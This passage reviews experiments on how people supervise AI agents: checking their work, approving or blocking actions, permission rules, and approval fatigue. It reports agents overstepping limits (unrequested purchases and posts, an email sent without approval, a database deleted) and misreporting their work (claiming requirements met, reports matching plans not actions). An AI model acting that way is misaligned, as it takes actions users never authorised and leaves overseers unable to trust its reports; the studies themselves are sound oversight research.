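
The researchers tested each design on its own three tasks, so the tasks may account for the differences. Each figure in the first column comes from only 23 judgments. For some tasks, the researchers counted "insufficient information" as correct, so the remainder is not exactly the share of errors that people accepted.

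In the third study, the researchers tested a new interface built around the specification, with each requirement and assumption linked to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers from an agent running on GPT-5, four with the old interface and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. This was a fairer test because the researchers balanced the tasks across the two interfaces.

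| | Old display | New display | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when they found the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when they missed the error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The accuracy figures amount to 35 right judgments out of 48 with the old display and 37 with the new one. The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so overreliance was 46% both times. The improvement came from the correct answers, two of which people rejected with the old display but accepted with the new one.

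Twelve people are enough to show that experienced users miss such errors and to learn how they justify their decisions, but too few to show that the new interface makes no difference to accuracy. A rough calculation that treats the judgments as independent gives a range for its effect on accuracy from 13 points worse to 21 points better. The time saved could also be due to chance.

Of these three differences, only the rise in confidence has an interval that excludes zero, and it barely does. It compares 11 judgments with 11 others, and the same person may have made more than one. The result is a good reason to run a larger experiment, but it does not establish that the interface makes people more confident in their mistakes.

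The checklist's design is a plausible cause, though. The researchers based the checklist on the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement got a green check mark if the agent wrongly reported meeting it. Participants who trusted the mark therefore accepted the agent's error.

### When the process looks reasonable

Participants in the second study often accepted a wrong answer because the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Others pointed to supporting evidence.

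A reasonable-looking process affects someone checking an agent's work much as a fluent explanation affects someone reading a chatbot's answer. People rated the explanations of the fictional model Theta as equally good whether its answers were right or wrong. For the aquarium question, a sensible plan is to find the prices, add up four visits and compare the total with the cost of passes. An agent can follow this plan whether it finds the youth price or guesses it, so approving of the plan doesn't help the user tell which it did.

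A record of a model's reasoning can mislead people in the same way when there are no actions to review. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people trusted incorrect answers 41.9% of the time when they saw the model's reasoning trace and 43.6% of the time when they saw a summary of it. With 25 people in each condition, this difference is far too small to suggest that the trace protected people better than the summary.

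Developers use similar shortcuts at work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them from one company. Several treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, and some skimmed its summary for signs of trouble. But in the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed, agents abandoned an average of 28% of the steps they had planned. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the actions. A developer who compares the report with the plan may therefore find that the two match even though the agent did something else. Such departures are not necessarily errors, however, and developers were no more likely to change the agent's code after one.

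Hiding the process would not solve the problem. Some participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study found errors by noticing that the agent had skipped a necessary step, and some felt lost when the specification separated the result from the process. Users can spot a bad plan from an overview of the process, but they need the details to find a step that was executed badly.

### Code that passes its checks

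*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) reported an experiment with planted errors in a coding agent's work. The 36 participants, who all knew at least basic Python, each completed six short programming tasks. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks. In two others, it left a silent defect, meaning that the code passed the supplied checks but broke one of the requirements. In the remaining two, the failure was visible because the checks failed and a comment pointed out the problem.

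Participants could read and edit the code, run it with their own inputs, and question the agent. The code had to pass the checks before they could hand it in, but they were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was 4.30 for fixed defects and 4.12 for unfixed ones in the first round of tasks, and 4.22 and 3.94 in the second. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the code were a better indicator of whether they had fixed the defect, averaging 4.14 for fixed defects and 3.49 for unfixed ones.

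Dissanayake and colleagues report that people readily identified visible failures, but they give no detection rate. The rate would mean little, because a comment revealed the error and people could not submit the code until it passed the checks. The correct code had no error to detect. They also give no average confidence for the visible-failure and correct-code conditions, so it is unclear whether people felt less sure of silently defective code than of correct code.

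In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, participants did more than run the required checks. The next table shows how far their checking went.

| Furthest point reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognizing it | 5 |
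| Recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

One task was to calculate what each member of a club owed. The defective code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. If a member has a $50 charge and a $50 refund, the balance should be zero, but the defective code gives $50. Only a test that includes a refund can expose this defect. A test with a $50 charge and a cancelled $30 charge checks a real requirement, but both the correct and the defective code give $50.

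Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, makes this precise:

$$\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{defective}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{defective})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{correct})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{defective})}$$

If correct and defective code are equally likely to pass a test, a pass should not change anyone's confidence in the code. Repeating the test doesn't help. Asking the agent to "check the code" may not help either, unless the agent happens to consider a case that exposes the defect.

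Programming skill seems to have helped people choose better tests. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents was not associated with fixing more defects. This is one of the few experiments to measure both kinds of experience, and it suggests that frequent use of agents does not by itself teach people to catch the agents' errors.

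People also improved after learning how their first three solutions had done. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do additional checks, but they recognized the defect more often. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, or from suspicion that the tasks contained traps.

A visible failure may briefly make people more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and overall, people did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one.

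### Letting the agent write the tests

Developers can ask an agent to write tests for its own code, and some of those interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, suggests that this is unwise. Agents' average pass rate on the benchmark's hidden tests was 52.9% when their own final tests passed and 47.9% when they failed. The comparison covers attempts at the same stage of the same task, so differences in difficulty don't explain the small gap.

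The developer could review the tests instead of the code, but she might miss errors there too. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, July 2026) reports an experiment in which 86 programmers judged assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a program's result. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both older models. The programmers were right about 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, with similar confidence. Plain-language explanations did not help overall, and poor ones raised confidence from 3.99 out of 5 with no explanation to 4.25.

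### Compared with checking an answer

People accepted 46% of the web agent's wrong answers in the controlled study and left 61% of the silent defects unfixed. They accepted 83% of Theta's wrong answers when these came with an explanation but no sources. The tasks and errors differed too much for the lower figures to show that an agent's work is easier to check. The web agent's reviewers were also explicitly asked to decide whether each answer was right, which ordinary users may never consider.

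The agent experiments also had no control group, and participants didn't give their own answer before seeing the agent's, so the experiments don't show how many of the errors the agent caused. Some participants might have forgotten the refunds even if they had written the code themselves.

In the earlier experiments, aids worked best when people could check an answer they doubted. Here people had websites, screenshots and code they could run, but they still missed many errors. They also needed to know which detail to doubt. On the cost-benefit account, rerunning an example that the code already passes takes effort without making a person more likely to reach the right answer, and it may leave her believing she has checked the work.

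## Approving or blocking an agent's actions before they run

A person who approves an agent's actions one at a time can stop a bad one before it takes effect, whereas a person who reviews finished work can only repair the error. In an approval experiment, the agent proposes an action, such as sending a file, and waits for the person to allow or deny it. Researchers count how many bad actions people allow, which is overreliance, and how many good ones they deny, which is underreliance.

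Many commercial agents already pause for the user's approval before acting. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the simplest approval screens only let the user allow or deny an action. Others also let the user attach comments or edit the action before approving it, for example to change a recipient.

Researchers measure overreliance in these decisions by the unsafe approval rate, which is the share of rule-breaking proposed actions that a reviewer approves. A reviewer who denied everything would have a rate of zero, so researchers also report how many legitimate actions people approve.

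Some experiments count overreach instead of broken rules. Overreach is an agent action that the user's assigned task did not call for. It is harder to score because a user may welcome an action she never requested.

### Rules that people set in advance

Approving every action is tedious, so a user might prefer to set rules once and let the system apply them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this approach with two others. In the study, 113 US residents who did not work in software each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions.

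Eleven of the actions served the day's stated goals, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as adding $12 travel insurance, posting publicly that the user was travelling, or reading her private messages. The participants worked under one of three systems:

- **Approving everything.** 34 people allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Model review.** 44 people worked with a system in which Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, had sorted the actions beforehand. Eight ran automatically, and the participant decided on the other ten.
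- **User-written rules.** 35 people first set a rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. The assistant could act automatically, ask first or never act. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and always ran.

| | Approving everything | Model review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
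| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People with their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people approving everything (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than people using model review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. All three systems let most necessary actions through.

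The rules blocked so little because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask first," which left each decision to them. Across the whole group, 148 of 245 overreach actions ran. Participants had approved 133 of these by hand, and the other 15 ran automatically under permissive rules.

Both actions that accessed private information were overreach, so the stricter rule, "never", would have blocked them without stopping any necessary action. Only 10 of the 35 people chose it, but keeping the decision open was reasonable because they did not know what the assistant would propose.

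In the model-review group, Claude referred all seven overreach actions to the participant, along with three necessary ones, and participants still approved 46% of the overreach. If the system had refused these ten actions instead of asking about them, it would have blocked all the overreach, but also the airport ride and two harmless deletions.

### Who was asked, and what counted as overreach

Yan began by assigning people to the three systems at random, but later recruited more people only for the group with user-written rules. These later recruits made up 19 of the 35 people in that group and may have differed from the others. But the result held among the people assigned at random, where those with rules blocked 25.0 points less overreach than those who approved everything (9.8 to 40.2).

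When the assistant asked about an overreach action, people who set their own rules approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% for people asked to approve every action and 46.1% for those with model review. This is not a randomized comparison, because people whose rule was "never" did not get a request. Those who did get one may have been more willing to approve from the start.

Selection cannot account for the whole gap, however. Even if everyone who did not get a request would have refused, participants with rules would still have approved 133 of 245 overreach actions (54%), more than either of the other groups. People who have set rules may feel that they have already taken precautions, but the experiment did not test this. Participants reported a strong sense of control under all three systems.

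One of the seven actions counted as overreach, a call to the airport to confirm the flight, may not have been an error. Of the 109 people who got the request, 98 approved it, and many travellers would want an assistant to make that call even if they had not thought to ask for it. Excluding the call doesn't change the order of the three systems. People asked to approve every action blocked 68% of the remaining overreach, those with model review 60%, and those with their own rules about 45%.

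Other approvals are harder to explain as help that people wanted. Before the simulated day, participants had answered questions about similar actions. People in the rules group later received requests for 56 overreach actions of a kind they had said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of them. They may have changed their minds when they saw the actual proposal, or they may have clicked without thinking much. No one stood to lose money or privacy, since the assistant had no access to real accounts. The results measure how often people allowed the agent to go beyond its task, but not how often they would regret allowing it.

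### What the approval screen shows

Yan's requests described each action in plain language, but a description may not reveal that the action breaks a rule. Suppose a user tells an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. The agent then asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, but the agent built the file from the raw invoice rows. To notice the problem, the reviewer must connect the request to that earlier step and to the original instruction.

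Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four approval screens on decisions like this one. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and showed each screen to 20 of them. Each person made 12 decisions about email, shared documents or purchasing, for a total of 960. The screens differed in what they showed:

- **Short description.** An ordinary approval request with a brief account of the next action.
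- **Exact details.** The same request with the details of the action, such as the file and the recipient.
- **Full log.** The exact details, the user's original instruction, and a list of all earlier events in time order.
- **Consequence ledger.** The same facts as the full log, arranged around the effect of the action. For the invoice case, a sentence above the buttons stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It did not state whether this broke the user's instruction. Reviewers could open the events that supported it.

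| Screen | Bad actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

When reviewers saw the ledger instead of the short description, their approval rate fell by 30.8 percentage points for unsafe actions and 5.8 points for legitimate ones. Reviewers with more evidence were therefore better at telling unsafe actions from legitimate ones, not just more cautious. They answered 81.7% of comprehension questions correctly with the ledger and 57.1% with the short description. Using the ledger also required more effort, and the median decision took about twice as long.

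Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, and it is less clear whether rearranging them helped. Reviewers approved 39 of 120 bad actions with the full log and 29 with the ledger. After adjustment, the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% credible interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on a connection across several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 bad actions with either screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single sentence may be too short to convey such a chain. They describe their analyses, which were not preregistered, as exploratory.

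Half of the proposals in the experiment were bad, far more than a user would normally see. If only ten of 1,000 proposed actions were bad, and reviewers approved the same shares of bad and legitimate actions as in the experiment, they would approve about three fewer bad actions with the ledger than with the short description, but deny about 58 more legitimate ones. The true figures could be quite different, because people may review less carefully when bad proposals are rare.

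The experiment also assumed that the ledger's statements were correct. In use, a monitoring program would have to infer the consequences from a record of the agent's actions. In a separate test without participants, the researchers' program flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. The researchers have not yet tested whether reviewers notice a wrong or incomplete statement. Reviewers may miss them, since the web agent's reviewers accepted errors that carried a green check mark.

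Such a program can also block actions without asking anyone. In runs with the small model Llama 3.1 8B, blocking every flagged or unknown action cut the runs with an unauthorized effect from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed legitimate tasks fell only from 104 to 100 out of 120. The program was tested on different cases from the ones people reviewed, so these results don't show that it outperforms a person. But they support the researchers' suggestion that the program should block clear violations and send people the cases it can't decide, with a note of what evidence is missing.

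### Changing the plan or the individual steps

A user can also correct the agent's plan before the agent proposes any action. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested both kinds of involvement with 248 crowdworkers. The agent, which ran on an old model, GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote a plan and then turned each step into an action in a simulated environment.

Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or change each action, some could do both, and some could do neither. Everyone worked on the same six tasks, including exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking flights. The researchers chose three tasks where the agent's plan was flawed and three where it was correct. The table shows how often the task ended with the right result.

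| Task | No involvement | Actions only | Plan only | Plan and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Set alarms (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Plan a trip (correct plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Involvement made no significant difference on average, because it helped on some tasks and hurt on others. The plan for the currency task put two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it left out a transaction. People who could edit the plan could have fixed this by splitting the step in two, but nearly nine in ten of them still ended with the wrong result.

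On the alarm task, the plan needed no changes, and people who could edit it did worse. The trip task had a good plan too, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Approving each action let people correct this, and more of them ended with the right trip, though more than three quarters still did not.

Of the 124 participants who could change actions, 114 did so at least once, and 104 of the 121 who could edit plans changed at least one, so most were doing more than clicking through. But they often left the flaw alone and changed something that was right. An interface that encourages people to intervene may therefore increase underreliance without much reducing overreliance. People who were involved at both stages also reported a higher mental load, and involvement at either stage made them less confident in that stage's outcome.

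He and colleagues had expected involvement to help people judge when to trust the agent, but found no such benefit. The problem was clearest in the currency task, where 80% to 89% of people who could not edit the plan trusted it to give the right result, though it never did.

The study's measure of trust is less convincing on the credit card task. Participants rated whether carrying out the plan could produce a correct outcome, but the measure counts trust as misplaced whenever the plan has any flaw. The credit card plan had a flaw, yet the agent got the right result 78% of the time when it carried out the plan alone, so participants had good reason to trust it.

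### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

In the experiments described so far, the agent stopped and waited for a decision. A user may instead watch the agent work and step in if something looks wrong. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested this on 16 imitation websites for shopping, social media and video. Each site contained one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data.

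The 22 participants did eight tasks alone. For the other eight, they watched recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent that used websites by clicking and typing. Letting the recording continue counted as approval, and skipping it counted as disagreement.

Averaged over the 16 tasks, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising the agent. The researchers write that people did better with the agent in 14 tasks, but their own figures for each task show that people did better in ten, equally well in four and worse in two. Each of those figures comes from only about 11 people.

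Much of this success may belong to Operator. When the researchers tested it without a supervisor, it avoided the manipulation in 11 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other five. In the 11 tasks that it had handled by itself, at least 90% of the supervisors avoided the manipulation as well. The five tasks in which it had stopped to ask are a better test of the person's judgment:

| Manipulative design | Avoided alone | Avoided when supervising |
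|---|---|---|
| Harmful setting chosen in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Registration that looked compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Important information disguised | 20.0% | 33.3% |

Supervisors allowed the manipulation in almost half of these cases. They still did better than people alone, except on the registration task, where participants tended to see creating an account as normal.

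Tang and colleagues attribute the improvement to caution. Participants often ended a task when Operator did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions, and this counted as avoidance even if they had not noticed the manipulation. Every website was manipulative, so a person who skipped every recording would have had a perfect score. The experiment therefore has no equivalent of the legitimate approval rate, so it can't show how many harmless tasks the same caution would have stopped.

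Supervising also narrowed people's attention. They reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of cases when supervising, compared with 59% when working alone. Several looked only at the product Operator had selected. "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones," one participant said. The screen showed the agent's written plan beside its live actions, and eight people described switching between the two. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, which left them less attention for the website.

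### How often the agent should stop

Watching an agent constantly defeats much of the purpose of using one, but checking only at the end lets an early error spoil everything after it. Zhou, Roy and colleagues looked for a compromise in *When Should Users Check?* (2026). They first watched eight people use commercial agents. When the result was wrong, these people usually went back to the start, searched for the first bad step, told the agent how to correct it, and waited for the agent to redo the rest. Seven of the eight disliked having to check only at the end.

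The researchers turned this pattern into a model that chooses when the agent should stop. For each stretch of work between two checks, it estimates the time that supervision will take:

$$\text{expected time} = \text{time to confirm} + P(\text{error}) \times (\text{time to find, correct and redo})$$

Longer stretches between checks need fewer confirmations, but they are more likely to contain an error and leave more work to search and redo. Suppose a task has ten steps and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If the user checks only at the end, there is a 40% chance of an error, possibly as early as the first step. With an extra check after step five, each half has a 23% chance of containing an error, and the agent never has to redo more than five steps. The model selects the stopping points that give the lowest total time, which puts more checks where the agent is less reliable.

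Zhou and colleagues compared this schedule with a single check at the end. The 48 participants used both while supervising a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. The simulation fixed the agent's speed and accuracy. The intermediate checks reduced the average time to complete a task by 13.54%, and 39 participants (81%) preferred them.

These results measure time and preference, not whether people approve unsafe actions. The model assumes that a person who checks a step can tell whether it is right. This wasn't always true in the researchers' first study, where people failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. If a reviewer wrongly confirms a step, the model also treats all the earlier steps as correct and never directs the reviewer back to them, so a missed error may be harder to find later.

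The model also measures how bad an error is by how long it takes to fix. That works for a badly cropped image, which the agent can crop again, but emails and payments are harder to undo. A schedule that minimizes time could let such actions run between checks, so a designer would need to add a separate approval for them.

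## How far findings about judgments apply to delegated actions

Most experiments on overreliance ask people to judge answers, and far fewer put them in charge of an agent. In both settings, people accept many plausible errors, and clearer evidence helps them reject some. But seven differences between the settings could change how often people accept errors and how much harm follows.

| Feature | Judging an answer | Supervising an agent | State of the evidence |
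|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as an error | A false answer | An effect the user did not authorize, even if the agent did it well | Shows a difference |
| How rare errors are | Often half of the trials | Probably rare in ordinary use | Missing for agents |
| Cost of checking | Reading or searching | Also tracing earlier steps and reviewing again after each fix | Shows partial transfer |
| Number of steps | Usually one | Often dozens | Shows a difference, by arithmetic |
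| Time to intervene | As long as the person likes | Until the next action runs | Missing |
| Undoing the effect | The person can drop the answer before using it | Some effects are permanent | Shows different preferences; missing for care in checking |
| Choice to delegate | Researchers usually make it | The user makes it before seeing any output | Missing for agents, but people delegate simpler tasks badly |

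Records of real failures suggest that the two settings have much in common. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 documented incidents into 12 kinds of failure between people and AI systems. All 12 occurred both when the user took part in every decision and when the system led the work. When the system had more autonomy, however, the harm sometimes reached people who had never used it, or could not be undone.

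### Good work that nobody authorized

An answer is wrong if it is false, but an agent can do something well that its user did not want done. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, studied this with 20 computer science students. The students gave five tasks involving invented documents to OpenClaw, an agent that can run commands, edit files and send messages from the user's computer. They rated it after each task on scales from 1 to 5.

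| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to be asked first | Need to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 | 3.80 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 | 3.65 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 | 3.15 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 | 3.35 |

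OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the student first. All 20 students objected, including one who had told it to send the email once it was written. On the schedule task, eight were surprised that it had saved a file without telling them. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret," in which the user accepts that the agent did the work competently but regrets that it acted without asking.

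The researchers suggest that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, and that high stakes alone are not enough. They base this on the submission task, which they classed as high-stakes and irreversible. But the agent only identified the right file in that task, and the student could still check it before submitting. The email was therefore the only task in which the agent itself did something permanent, and also the only one that reached another person. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate these two factors.

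Two other features of the email task could explain part of the result. It had the lowest success rating, so students may have trusted the agent less because its work was worse. They also gave their ratings after the agent had surprised them, which could have strengthened their preference for being asked.

That wish does not show that they would have checked the email carefully. Their need to verify the result did not differ significantly between tasks, and the researchers planted no errors for them to catch. In Yan's permission experiment, people who had mostly chosen to be asked first still approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about.

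### What happens over many steps

Suppose that an agent takes a wrong action at any given step with probability *p*, and that its user catches a wrong action before it runs with probability *c*. The chance that a wrong action gets through at that step is *p*(1 − *c*), so the chance that none does is 1 − *p*(1 − *c*). If the steps are independent, multiplying this number by itself *k* times gives the chance that none gets through in *k* steps. The chance that at least one wrong action runs is therefore

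$$1 - \left(1 - p(1-c)\right)^k$$

The table gives this chance for an agent that errs on 2% of its steps.

| Steps | No checking | User catches 60% | User catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 18% | 8% | 2% |
| 30 | 45% | 21% | 6% |
| 60 | 70% | 38% | 11% |

Catching 60% of errors would be a good result in most of the experiments on single answers, but over 30 steps, at least one wrong action would get through in about one task in five. To reduce that to one task in 20, the user would have to catch 91% of errors. Tasks can also be about twice as long, since the median coding session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed had 59 actions.

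Mistaken refusals add up in the same way. A user who blocks 5% of correct actions has about a 78% chance of blocking at least one in 30 steps. She may then turn off the approval requests, even though she judges each action fairly well.

The same arithmetic applies to someone who asks a chatbot 30 separate questions, but one false answer usually doesn't affect the other 29, whereas one wrong action can ruin the whole task.

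Real steps are rarely independent, and this can move the risk in either direction:

- **Errors come in clusters.** An agent that has misread its instructions may get most of the later steps wrong, while one that understood them makes few mistakes. For the same average error rate, fewer runs then contain an error, but those runs contain many.
- **Some reviewers catch far more than others.** If 60% of users catch every error and 40% catch none, the average catch rate is still 60%. A wrong action then gets through in 18% of 30-step runs instead of 21%, but the risk is zero for the first group and 45% for the second.
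- **Attention fades.** If a user catches 60% of errors in the first ten steps and 20% in the next twenty, the risk rises from 21% to 33%.
- **Agents drift.** One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that after 30 minutes to an hour, an agent starts doing things he never asked for. An error rate measured on short tasks would then be too low for long ones.
- **A catch can change what follows.** A user who spots one error may correct the agent's course or stop it, which prevents later errors.

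The formula also assumes that every violation happens at a single step. In the four-screen experiment, some violations came from combining steps that were harmless on their own, so adding up the risk of each step would miss them.

An error rate of 2% also means that a user sees 49 right actions for every wrong one. In the approval experiments, between 39% and 50% of the proposed actions were bad, and none varied that share. Students who learned that a chatbot had been right four times in a row were more likely to accept its next error. So people may well catch fewer errors when errors are rare, though nobody seems to have tested this with agents.

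### Checking an agent while it works

The four-screen experiment partly supports the cost-benefit account for agents, because people approved fewer bad actions when the screen gave them the facts they needed. But supervising an agent takes work that judging an answer doesn't. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 had to review the code again after every correction, because the agent might have changed other parts too. Redirecting an agent midway often failed, so some developers stopped it, rewrote the instructions and started again.

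These developers rarely watched their agents work. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers split their work into small tasks, which finished quickly and were easier to review afterwards. How closely the developers checked code also depended on its purpose. One let agents "run wild" on prototypes, while another read every line that would go into a larger system.

A newer study suggests that people supervise agents more actively. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. In the survey, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary. This is consistent with the earlier interviews, because someone can step in occasionally without watching all the time. Both studies rely on self-reports, which may overstate how thoroughly people check.

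Neither study shows how well people catch an error when they have only seconds, and the approval experiments can't either, because their agents waited for an answer. Tang and colleagues had people watch recordings of an agent and pause them whenever they liked, so people could always keep up with the agent. In real incidents, people sometimes have no chance to intervene. Wang and colleagues describe how a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a founder's database in July 2025, and the founder found out only afterwards.

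The most severe errors may also be the hardest to notice. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) showed 73 experienced users descriptions of failures, and participants expected the failures they rated as more severe to be harder to notice. If the participants are right, an average catch rate overstates how well supervision protects against harm. But these are opinions about described scenarios, and people who had experienced a failure thought it was easier to notice than people who had not.

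### Choosing what to hand over

In most experiments on AI answers, the researchers decide when participants see the AI's output. A person who uses an agent decides whether to give it the task before there is any output to judge.

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, studied delegation between people and an AI in classification tasks. The AI was a classifier, not an agent, and was more accurate than the people. Together, they were more accurate than the AI alone when the AI passed some cases to people, but not when people chose which cases to pass to the AI.

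A person who is less accurate than an AI can still improve the total if she takes the cases the AI is unsure about. Suppose an AI gets 82 of 100 cases right: 72 of the 75 it is sure about and 10 of the 25 it is unsure about. A person gets 60% of cases right, whether or not the AI is sure about them. If the AI passes her the 25 unsure cases, she gets 15 right and the total rises to 87. If she instead chooses 25 cases to keep but can't tell which ones the AI is likely to get wrong, she again gets 15 right, while the AI gets 61 or 62 of the other 75. The total is then about 77, compared with 82 for the AI alone.

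*Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, reports that participants delegated badly because they misjudged their own ability, not because they were reluctant to use the AI. It also reports that they tried diligently to follow a delegation strategy when the researchers gave them one. Encouraging people to trust AI more would therefore not have solved the problem.

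The same weakness could lead people to give agents the wrong tasks, but these experiments can't establish that. Delegating an errand may require giving the agent access to an email or bank account, as well as letting it make a decision as in a classification task. The students in Pochampally and colleagues' study had to give the agent all five tasks, so their ratings show how they felt about delegating but not which tasks they would have chosen to delegate.

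Interviews suggest that people consider an agent's access as well as its ability when they delegate. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 98.1% of the practitioners who answered questions about permissions were more willing to let an agent read than to grant other kinds of access, and 61.7% said they would never give it sensitive data. But people also delegate work they can't judge. One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". Delegating may have been sensible, since the agent probably knew Go better than he did, but he was poorly placed to notice its mistakes.

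### Why people approve almost everything

Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests, and presents this as a sign that reviewing requests can become habitual. But the approval rate alone can't show how carefully people review requests, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 3% of the requests were bad.

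Anthropic therefore ran a test with dangerous commands. According to the software blog Hyrax, the testers blocked 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. The unsafe approval rate was thus about 86%, far above the 24% to 55% in the four-screen experiment. At a catch rate of 13.6%, supervision would lower the 30-step risk calculated above only from 45% to 41%.

Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The company has an interest in that result because it was making the reviewer the default. The comparison is also incomplete without the share of harmless commands that each blocked.

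People may approve a request out of habit or fatigue, or because they have good reason to trust the agent. The data contain some evidence for each.

**Habit** means approving by reflex, whatever the request contains. In Salerno and colleagues' survey of practitioners, 20.6% said they approve requests by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. But habit can't be the whole explanation, because 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them.

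**Fatigue** means that attention declines as a person reviews more requests. Hyrax reports that in Anthropic's test, people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain this drop, but someone who has seen 50 mostly harmless requests also has reason to expect the next one to be harmless. A break could help separate the two explanations, because it should restore attention without changing what the person has learned about the agent.

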